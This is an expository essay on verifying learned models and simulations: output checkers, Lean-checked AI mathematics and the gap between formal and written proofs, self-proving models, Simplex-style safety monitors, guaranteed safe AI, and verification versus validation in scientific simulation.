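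Dividing the work between proof assistants and automatic verifiers suits the tools. Daggitt and colleagues report that proof assistants alone have handled networks of only a few hundred units, while automatic verifiers have handled networks with millions. But the car's controller is a simple network with two inputs, and its proof depends on the limits assumed for the wind and the sensor. The proof does not cover a gust that shifts the wind by 2 units, and only measurements on real roads can show how often such gusts occur.

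## Checking each output instead of the model

If someone needs one answer from a network and can check it, they don't need to verify the network itself or prove anything about its other possible answers. For example, if a model outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it, whether the model calculated, remembered or guessed the factors. Finding them by trial division would take 23 divisions, one for each prime from 2 to 83.

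The multiplication confirms only that 83 and 97 are factors. A user who wants prime factors also has to check that neither number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

### Programs that check and programs that give evidence

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of checking a program's individual outputs. Their checker receives a program and an input, and it can run the program on that input and others. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must almost always reject it. Neither condition depends on how the program works. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to do less work than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent running the program under test. Otherwise the checker could be a second solver with the same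 mistakes.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s for multiplying tables of numbers shows how much work a checker can save. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables A and B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. To check a proposed product C, the checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

A·(B·r) = C·r

This takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ for at least half of all possible lists, so a wrong C passes the test on 20 random lists less than once in a million times. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplications like the one that produced C, so the test, with some tolerance for rounding, could catch a faulty chip. A badly trained network would still pass because its multiplications are correct.

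Some answers are hard to check on their own. Suppose a host wants to seat 20 guests at two tables so that no two enemies share one. If a program finds a seating plan, the host can check it. If the program answers that no plan exists, the host would have to try about half a million plans to be sure. A certifying algorithm supplies evidence along with the answer. Here it could name three guests who are all enemies of each other, since two of them would have to share a table. In general, the evidence is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* uses the abstract version of this problem, in which the program returns either a two-colouring of a network's points or a cycle of odd length.

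The evidence is a certificate, which Mehlhorn calls a witness. He requires an elementary proof that a valid witness guarantees a correct answer, and a simple, fast checker whose correctness is obvious or easy to establish. He and Stefan Näher adopted this in 1995 as the design principle for LEDA, a large library of algorithms.

A faulty checker could accept every answer, so someone has to verify it too. *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes how Rizkallah and her colleagues verified checkers from LEDA using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. This was feasible because a checker is much simpler than the algorithm whose answers it checks. But the result still depends on the proof assistant being correct. Letting a verifier verify itself doesn't help, because an error could make it wrongly certify itself, as *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out. In practice,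 people stop verifying once they reach a program small enough for experts to read.

### Checking a model's mathematics

A mathematical proof is already a certificate, but a long one written in ordinary language takes experts weeks or months to check. In the proof assistant Lean, the writer spells out every step in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

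On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

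The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error. None of the three had Lean proofs, as thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because the withdrawals trace back to a single error, which had a better than even chance of being among the results without Lean proofs anyway. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the 42% of results that have Lean proofs.

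Readers of the remaining manuscripts must again judge the model by its record. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures would help a reader judge how far to trust an unchecked proof, though they don't affect a proof that Lean has checked, which is valid however many attempts came before it.

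Formalizing a proof can take less work than finding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

### What the formal proof is a proof of

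Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 is 5. A theorem about subtraction can therefore be true on paper but false in Lean, or the reverse. Contradictory conditions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. *Every number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes* has a valid one-line proof because no such numbers exist. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, asks readers to report statements that don't match the original problem.

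Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a false proof of it, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and a request to write a version in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check confirms the theorem, but the original proof is still wrong.

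Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a solution's derivatives, up to some order, using four further derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code uses five, so it is weaker, and it comes from a different calculation. Another bound in the Lean code contains a quantity that the paper's version lacks. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

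The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative lemma for another problem is relying on something that Lean hasn't checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in translating mathematics into formal language. This is a worst-case result, and experts can still read a particular statement and agree on what it means. The statement of a theorem is also usually far shorter than its proof.

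### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to supply its own certificate. A fixed program, the verifier, receives the model's answer and may ask it questions before deciding whether to accept. The verifier must be sound, which means that no model, however it replies, can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small probability. A model is self-proving at rate β if, for inputs drawn at random from a given distribution,

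Pr(the verifier accepts the model's answer) ≥ β

Their experiments use the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. Take 8,051 and 7,469, and suppose the model answers 97. As evidence it supplies the numbers 13 and −14, and the verifier confirms that 97 divides both inputs and that

13 × 8,051 − 14 × 7,469 = 97

Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 97 and can't be larger than 97. If the model had answered 1, no evidence could have justified that answer, because every such combination of the two inputs is a multiple of 97.

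A small transformer that Amit and colleagues trained only on answers was nearly always right but couldn't prove its answers correct. After training on examples of proofs that a verifier had accepted, it proved about 60% of its answers. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, the figure rose above 95%. A second method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts its proof, so the model must already be able to produce an acceptable proof some of the time.

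The rate β depends on the distribution of inputs, as a test score does. On new kinds of input, a self-proving model may prove fewer of its answers correct. But the user can see each failure, unlike a classifier's mistakes, and the answers that the verifier accepts are as reliable as before. Someone has to write a sound verifier, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for tasks like recognizing a pedestrian.

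### A simpler controller in reserve

There isn't time to prove each steering command safe before a car acts on it, but the car can have a second controller ready. Lui Sha described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally drives the system. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches control to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

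Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only brakes. If the brakes slow the car by a metres per second every second, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the learned controller could do the worst thing possible and accelerate. If the engine can add 3 metres per second every second, the car could cover 2.015 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. The monitor must therefore take over unless the obstacle is farther away than

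2.015 + 20.3²/2a

| Road | Braking a | Distance at which the monitor must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 27.8 m |
| Wet | 5 | 43.2 m |
| Snow | 2 | 105.0 m |

The guarantee holds for any learned controller, including one that nobody has tested. A proof about the controller itself would have to cover its whole network and be redone after retraining. But the monitor needs an equation for braking, a value for *a* and a measurement of the distance. If *a* is set for a dry road and the road is covered in snow, the monitor takes over about 77 metres too late. If the distance comes from a learned pedestrian detector, the monitor will also miss any obstacle that the detector misses.

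### Predictions about the world

A checker can test at once whether factors, proofs and braking distances are correct, but whether a forecast is correct depends on an event that hasn't happened. A checker can still find some contradictions in advance. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and a 40% chance of rain on both Saturday and Sunday, at least one figure is wrong, because it can't rain on both days without raining on Saturday. Meteorologists can also check whether the winds in a forecast fit its pressure pattern. But a forecast that passes all such checks may still predict rain for a day that turns out dry, and no certificate from the model could rule that out.

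| Output | When someone can check it |
|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | Tomorrow |
| Where a drug attaches to a protein | After a laboratory measures the structure |
| A diagnosis from a scan | After a further test, if one exists |
| The Humboldt Glacier's ice loss by 2100 | In 2100 |

Observing the event doesn't always show whether a forecast was right. A 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. It should rain on about 700 of 1,000 days with that forecast, but counting the wet days tests the model's past record rather than any single output.

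Drug design falls in between. A prediction can be checked, but checking it takes far more work than producing it, the reverse of the factoring example. Checking can still be worthwhile when a model narrows the choice. For example, a chemist might have a model rank a million molecules and then test the top 50 in a laboratory. The chemist will find the bad molecules among those 50 but will miss any good ones that the model ranked too low.

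### Guaranteed safe AI

The car's monitor could check an action before anyone saw its result because it had an equation for braking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the car, the world model is the braking equation with its value of a, the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the proof is the calculation behind the table.

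The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to pursue the idea. Its plan was to use AI to help experts write world models and to find the proofs. A simpler program can check the proofs, but no such check exists for the world model.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the proposal fails here because proofs are about symbols, and a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. He doubts that anyone can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never harm anyone, for instance, would take a far more detailed account of the human body than biologists have. Developers turned to learning for many tasks because they had no equations, and the proposal would require them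 to have those equations after all.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be approximate, and want the models to represent what their builders don't know. Bengio and colleagues took this further in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They consider many hypotheses about the world, keep those that the data haven't made implausible, and reject an action if the most dangerous of them makes harm too likely. A car that can't rule out snow would start braking at 105 metres, even on a dry road. Their bounds on the probability of harm hold only if the true hypothesis is among the candidates. If the road has black ice but the candidates include nothing more slippery than snow, an action that ends in a crash can pass the check.

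The objection is therefore much weaker for braking than for biology. A world model needn't describe everything, and a cautious limit on how quickly a car can stop is enough to prevent some collisions whatever the learned controller does. Engineers can measure that limit on a test track and reuse it for every controller. Where nobody knows the equations, the builders would have to learn the world model from data and then find a way to check whether it was right.

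## What is lost without equations to verify against

Suppose a storm with winds of 60 metres per second is approaching a harbour with a 3-metre sea wall. A model forecasts that the sea will rise by 2.8 metres, so nobody leaves, and the water rises by 3.6 metres. The wind forecast was right, so the mistake lies in the model that turned wind into water level. Code verification would help engineers look for such a mistake before the storm, find it and correct it. Developers of a learned model have partial substitutes for each of the five benefits of code verification, but these substitutes differ widely in what they require.

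### Finding the fault

If the model was a simulation, the engineers can look for the fault first in the code, then in the numerical method and finally in the theory. They begin by repeating the code verification tests. If the program passes, they run the storm again on finer grids:

| Grid spacing | Forecast rise |
|---|---|
| 4 km | 2.80 m |
| 2 km | 3.10 m |
| 1 km | 3.25 m |

Each change is half the one before, as it should be for a first-order method, so the forecasts are converging to 3.40 metres. The coarse grid therefore caused 0.6 of the missing 0.8 metres. The other 0.2 metres must come from the theory or its inputs, such as the formula for wind drag on water or the map of the seabed. The code has to be checked first because a faulty program can converge too, as the one with the mistyped spring did.

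At this harbour, a wind of v metres per second raises the sea by v²/1000 metres. Suppose the developers had no equations, so they fitted a straight line to three past storms, with winds of 20, 30 and 40 metres per second. Their best line, 0.06v − 0.83, matches the three storms to within 0.07 metres and predicts a rise of 2.77 metres for a wind of 60 metres per second.

The forecast could be too low because the data contain no strong storms, because the architecture is a line and can't curve, or because the code that prepares the data discarded the most extreme readings. With a larger network, training might also have stopped too soon. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause. Adding the new storm to the data raises the line's forecast for it to 3.46 metres, but replacing the line with a parabola also raises it, to 3.6 metres, without any new data.

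A forecast can be wrong even when training worked as intended. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that weather models trained to minimize the average squared error tend to produce smooth forecasts when several sharp outcomes are possible. If a storm is equally likely to hit the harbour and raise the sea by 3.6 metres or to miss and raise it by 0.4 metres, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 2.0 metres, which is wrong in both cases.

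Engineers can estimate a simulation's numerical error separately from the gap between its output and the measured water level. Developers of a learned model can measure only the gap, and every fault contributes to it.

Tests of the training code restore part of this benefit with little effort, because gradient checks and the recovery of a known model can rule out many programming mistakes. To separate the data from the other possible causes, developers can train the same network on artificial storms from a simulation, including some with winds of 60. If the network learns to predict those, the real data become the most likely cause. A straight line would fail this test, which would point to the architecture. The test requires another round of training and a simulation of the harbour, which someone has to write from equations.

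### Testing before the storm

Code verification needs no observations, so engineers could have tested the simulation for a wind of 60 before any such storm occurred. Property tests and formal proofs also let developers check some properties of a learned model without observations. With no wind, the sea level should not change, but the line forecasts a fall of 0.83 metres, so testing that input would have shown that the line was wrong somewhere. Developers could also prove that the line's forecast never falls as the wind rises.

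These checks cover only the properties that an expert supplies. If the developers force the line through zero, the best fit becomes 0.034v. The new line has both properties, but its forecast for the storm drops to 2.05 metres, even further from the true value.

Engineers also know how fast a simulation's numerical error will shrink. Halving the grid spacing halves the error but takes about eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many cells and twice as many time steps. Only a few kinds of learned model, such as neural ODEs, have a comparable known rate. For other models, developers can measure how the error changes as they add data, but this takes many training runs and the results apply only to the conditions in the data. Even if the harbour had an unlimited record of storms with wind speeds spread evenly between 20 and 40 metres per second, the line's forecast for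 a wind of 60 would settle at 2.73 metres, slightly worse than the forecast from three storms.

### Why extrapolation suffers most

The storm's wind of 60 was 50% stronger than any in the record. A simulation's equations for moving water don't depend on that record, and the wide evidence for conservation of mass and momentum still supports them at that wind speed, whereas the only evidence for the straight line is three weaker storms.

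Developers can recover some of this support by building a known law into the model. If they know that wind drag on water grows with the square of the wind's speed, they can fit c·v² to the same three storms, which gives a c of 0.001 and a forecast of 3.6 metres. This requires knowing the law, which amounts to knowing part of the missing governing equation.

Learned weather models already have trouble with unprecedented extremes, and Beucler and colleagues think the problem is greater for climate. There are no data yet for many future conditions, and there never will be for some that scientists want to ask about, so learning the climate's response from observations alone appears infeasible. Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for learned climate models. Users must be able to vary each outside influence, such as greenhouse gases, independently of the others, and developers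 must test the model in conditions beyond its training data. Since the right answers for those conditions are often unknown, developers have to check for properties that experts expect.

Theory supports only the parts of a simulation that it covers. The formula for wind drag may itself come from measurements in weaker winds, so it could fail at 60 just as the line did.

### Why retraining is not a local repair

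Engineers who trace the last 0.2 metres to the drag formula can change that formula and rerun their tests without changing the equations for moving water. But retraining a learned model can change all its parameters at once. The table shows what happens when the developers add the fourth storm and refit the line.

| Wind (m/s) | Actual rise | Line fitted to three storms | Line fitted to four |
|---|---|---|---|
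| 20 | 0.40 m | 0.37 m | 0.20 m |
| 30 | 0.90 m | 0.97 m | 1.01 m |
| 40 | 1.60 m | 1.57 m | 1.83 m |
| 60 | 3.60 m | 2.77 m | 3.46 m |

The new line fits the great storm much better and the other three worse. A large network has far more parameters than a line, so it may fit the new storm without fitting the others worse, but nothing guarantees this. Developers can keep a permanent set of test cases and run it after each retraining. This takes little effort, but it can reveal worse forecasts only in cases with known answers.

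Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its output. Beucler and colleagues give the example of Typhoon Saola in 2023. Pangu-Weather and GenCast forecast its track realistically for the first few days but forecast its intensity poorly, which is consistent with known biases in the ERA5 data used to train such models. A small additional model, which estimated the maximum wind from the forecast conditions around the typhoon, recovered much of the missing skill. This repair is local, and its developers can remove it if it fails. But the additional model is also learned, so it has no equations to verify it against either.

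### Whether scientists can verify a complex simulation

The harbour example was simple enough that searching the code, numerical method and theory was easy. Usually a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong without showing which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2009 and 2010 that verification doesn't solve it for complex simulations, and Jebeile and Ardourel set out his case in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. When a model is complex and nonlinear, scientists can rarely prove that the program's output is close to the exact solution, so they compare it with the few known solutions, other programs, measurements and their physical intuition. Winsberg concludes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once", meaning that after these comparisons scientists judge whether the equations and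 the numerical method together are reliable enough for the purpose.

Johannes Lenhard adds that a simulation can't run until every adjustable parameter has a value, and that scientists often choose the values by comparing the output with observations. Suppose the harbour engineers had strengthened the drag until the forecasts on the 4 km grid matched past storms. The extra drag would hide the grid's numerical error, and refining the grid would make the forecasts for those storms too high. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that once the engineers have settled on a value, they can verify the program again with arguments that don't rely on observations. They are right about the code, since a manufactured solution works for any value of the drag. But the match with past storms would still depend on two errors cancelling, and the engineers would need to adjust the drag again for a finer grid.

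In 2015, Margaret Morrison replied that Winsberg overstates the problem. She argues that past mistakes with numerical methods don't make the methods unsound, and that verification is a structured procedure with techniques, such as the method of manufactured solutions, for particular kinds of error. She grants that verification isn't foolproof and that discretization error is hard to estimate.

Jebeile and Ardourel strengthen her case with the mathematics of convergence. A numerical scheme is consistent if the error it makes in a single step vanishes as the steps shrink, and stable if the values it produces stay within fixed bounds. According to the Lax theorem, a linear finite-difference scheme converges to the exact solution if and only if it is both. Scientists can establish convergence this way without observations, but the theorem applies to linear schemes, and Winsberg is mainly concerned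 with nonlinear models.

Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that Winsberg's account fits climate science, but that engineers in safety-critical fields can keep verification and validation apart. One of their examples is ADCIRC, a program that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study storm surges. It divides the sea and coast into more than 1.2 million elements. Researchers used Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for a counterexample, to check rules for joining the elements and for deciding when land changes from dry to wet. Winsberg accepted in 2018 that separating verification from validation more or less works in some engineering, such as simulations of the safety of nuclear weapons.

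### Keeping the verified parts fixed

Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, proposes separating verification and validation by dividing the work between modellers and simulationists. In his main example, a particle accelerator, modellers write programs for elementary processes, such as the magnetic field of a simple magnet, and verify them against exact solutions of the equations of electromagnetism. Simulationists combine these programs into a model of the whole accelerator and validate it against measurements. Pronskikh recommends that scientists never alter a verified program during validation, and that they simulate the same system with at least two different models. He thinks this would reduce the entanglement of verification and validation in many fields, if not all.

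His first rule would have stopped the harbour engineers from hiding the grid's error in the drag. It works when people can test the parts separately, but errors can also arise from how the parts interact. The second rule can't expose a mistake that all the models share. Pronskikh notes that the accelerator programs he discusses differ in their high-level assumptions but treat the underlying electromagnetism identically, so comparing them doesn't test their treatment of electromagnetism.

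Developers of learned models can easily follow the second rule by training networks with different architectures. The first rule is much harder because a network usually has no separately verified part to leave unchanged.

### Six programs that simulate galaxies

Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, rejects the claims that scientists can always separate verification from validation and that they must. He also doubts that ADCIRC supports Jebeile and Ardourel, because a consistent mesh doesn't make the equations solved on it accurate. The harbour model, for example, could have a flawless mesh and the wrong drag. ADCIRC does show that engineers can verify part of a complex nonlinear program without observations, but that isn't enough to establish Jebeile and Ardourel's case against Winsberg.

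Kadowaki starts by distinguishing between verifying one run and verifying a program for every input of interest. Proofs that limit the error for every input exist only for the simplest problems. The alternative is to test a representative sample of inputs with known answers. Manufactured solutions could supply such a sample, but the standard method needs smooth functions. Simulated galaxies contain shock waves, and the formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell can switch on and off abruptly. Extensions of the method can handle simple shocks if the tester aligns the grid with them in advance, which is impractical for turbulent gas.

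Kadowaki then examined the published tests of six galaxy simulation programs released between 2000 and 2015. The later programs generally came with more tests of gas flow. None released before 2008 came with a dedicated test of how gases mix when they slide past or press against each other, although astronomers had long known that this mixing was important. It affects, for example, how galaxies lose their gas.

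In late 2007, Agertz and colleagues published a comparison of programs simulating a dense cloud of gas in a supersonic wind. The cloud should break up and disperse. It generally did in programs that divide space into a grid, but it tended to stay together in traditional programs that represent gas as moving particles. Researchers traced much of this error to an artificial surface tension, which the particle method created wherever the density changed steeply. They developed new particle methods to correct it, and mixing tests became standard.

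Strict verification would have required scientists to find this error before comparing any simulation with real galaxies. Kadowaki thinks this demand is too cautious, because researchers can use their knowledge of physics to recognize numerical errors and learn from new tests how different methods fail. His history shows that a whole family of simulations went without an important check for years, but researchers eventually found the cause in the numerical method and could describe it as a physical effect. If a learned model had kept the cloud together, its developers would have had no corresponding term to look for.

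### How thoroughly scientists check their code

Formal verification can prove that a program meets a written specification. In a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with models and simulations, trial and error was the most common verification method, at 35.8%, followed by formal methods at 21.2%. Jebeile and Ardourel take this as a sign that formal methods are established and likely to spread. Kadowaki objects that the survey relied on self-reports and didn't distinguish proofs about a solution from supporting tools such as Alloy.

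Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, expect formal verification to remain confined to certain fields. They give several reasons:

- A proof covers only what the specification states, and nobody can prove that the specification captures the scientist's goal.
- Researchers often write a program to explore a new problem, so they can't specify in advance what it should do.
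- Each tool suits particular properties and programming languages. Tools for Matlab and Python, which many scientists use, are less developed than those for C.
- The tools take a long time to learn, while short-term funding and pressure to publish already discourage careful programming.

Formal methods are worth their cost when the task is standard, the team is well funded and failure would be disastrous. Airbus used the tool Astrée to prove that the A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of code, contains no runtime errors, such as division by zero. The proof doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly. Imbert and Ardourel also note that a leading textbook on verification and validation advises against formal methods for scientific software because they are expensive.

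In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) measured how much the results of scientific programs can differ when their developers rely on ordinary testing. His team compared nine commercial programs for processing seismic data, the echoes that oil and gas companies use to map underground rock. Rival companies had developed the programs separately, and each had about 750,000 lines of code. The team supplied the same data for all nine, along with a 46-page document fixing the steps and settings. The main sequence had 14 published algorithms, and the team compared the results after each one.

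After reading in the data, the programs agreed to within about 0.001%, except for two that had mistakes. By the end they agreed to only one or two significant figures. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, says that geologists need three figures to position a well reliably. Some programs had also shifted the data by one or two positions, a common counting mistake. The team removed these shifts before measuring the differences, which would otherwise have been larger.

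*How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) quotes a summary of the original results, in which disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. An algorithm averaged about 5,000 lines, so 14 of them would produce a difference of about 17%. The differences also followed patterns, which makes them more likely than random noise to mislead a geologist.

All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies, so carelessness does not adequately explain the disagreement between their programs. But the study covered one industry in the early 1990s, and it measured disagreement rather than error, because nobody knew the correct picture of the rock. Hatton later argued that the lessons still held because the companies' programming language and testing methods were still in use. The programs' results moved closer together each time a developer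 corrected a fault. The programs could still have shared some mistakes, since in other experiments separately written programs sometimes failed on the same inputs.

### A loss of kind or of degree

Many simulations, then, have had only some of the five benefits. One can still argue that learned models lack something different in kind, because even an incomplete check against equations compares a program with something other than data. The harbour engineers could calculate that their forecasts were approaching 3.40 metres before anyone measured the water. Hatton's programmers could correct their faults because they had published algorithms to consult. If nine teams trained nine networks on the same seismic records and got different pictures, they would have no such document to show which network was wrong.

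Property tests weaken this argument, because the expectation that the sea stays still without wind also comes from outside the storm data. But forecasts of 2.05 metres and 3.6 metres are both compatible with that expectation, while the equation v²/1000 allows only one of them. Developers who can state a few properties have lost less than those who can state none, but they still lack a reference that determines the answer.

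Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies the same standard to simulations and learned models, which would make the loss a matter of degree. On his view, scientists are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are right most of the time. They judge reliability by the system's technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and the social processes through which a research community comes to rely on it. They don't have to trace how the system reached a particular output. A model without governing equations lacks one source of support, but other indicators can make up for some of it.

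Durán doesn't consider high accuracy enough to show that a network is reliable. He describes a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to label people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals, and for which they reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán still considers the network unreliable, and points out that developers can obtain high accuracy by choosing suitable data and settings. Judging reliability therefore depends largely on the other indicators. For the harbour, the most useful one would be an expert's knowledge that drag grows with the square of the wind speed, which again supplies part of an equation.

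Learned models have the advantage of speed. Beucler and colleagues note that they produce weather forecasts with a fraction of the computation conventional models need. Suppose the harbour simulation takes an hour for each storm and the learned model takes a second. In a day, engineers could test the simulation on 24 storms, and developers could test the learned model on 86,400. If the storms were sampled at random and neither model failed, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the simulation's failure rate was below about 12%, and the developers could claim that the learned model's was below about 0.0035%.

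Many property tests can use all 86,400 storms because they don't require the actual water level. Accuracy tests require it, and the harbour has records of only four storms. The developers could simulate the other levels, but that would take almost ten years of computing, and they would need the equations to write the simulation.
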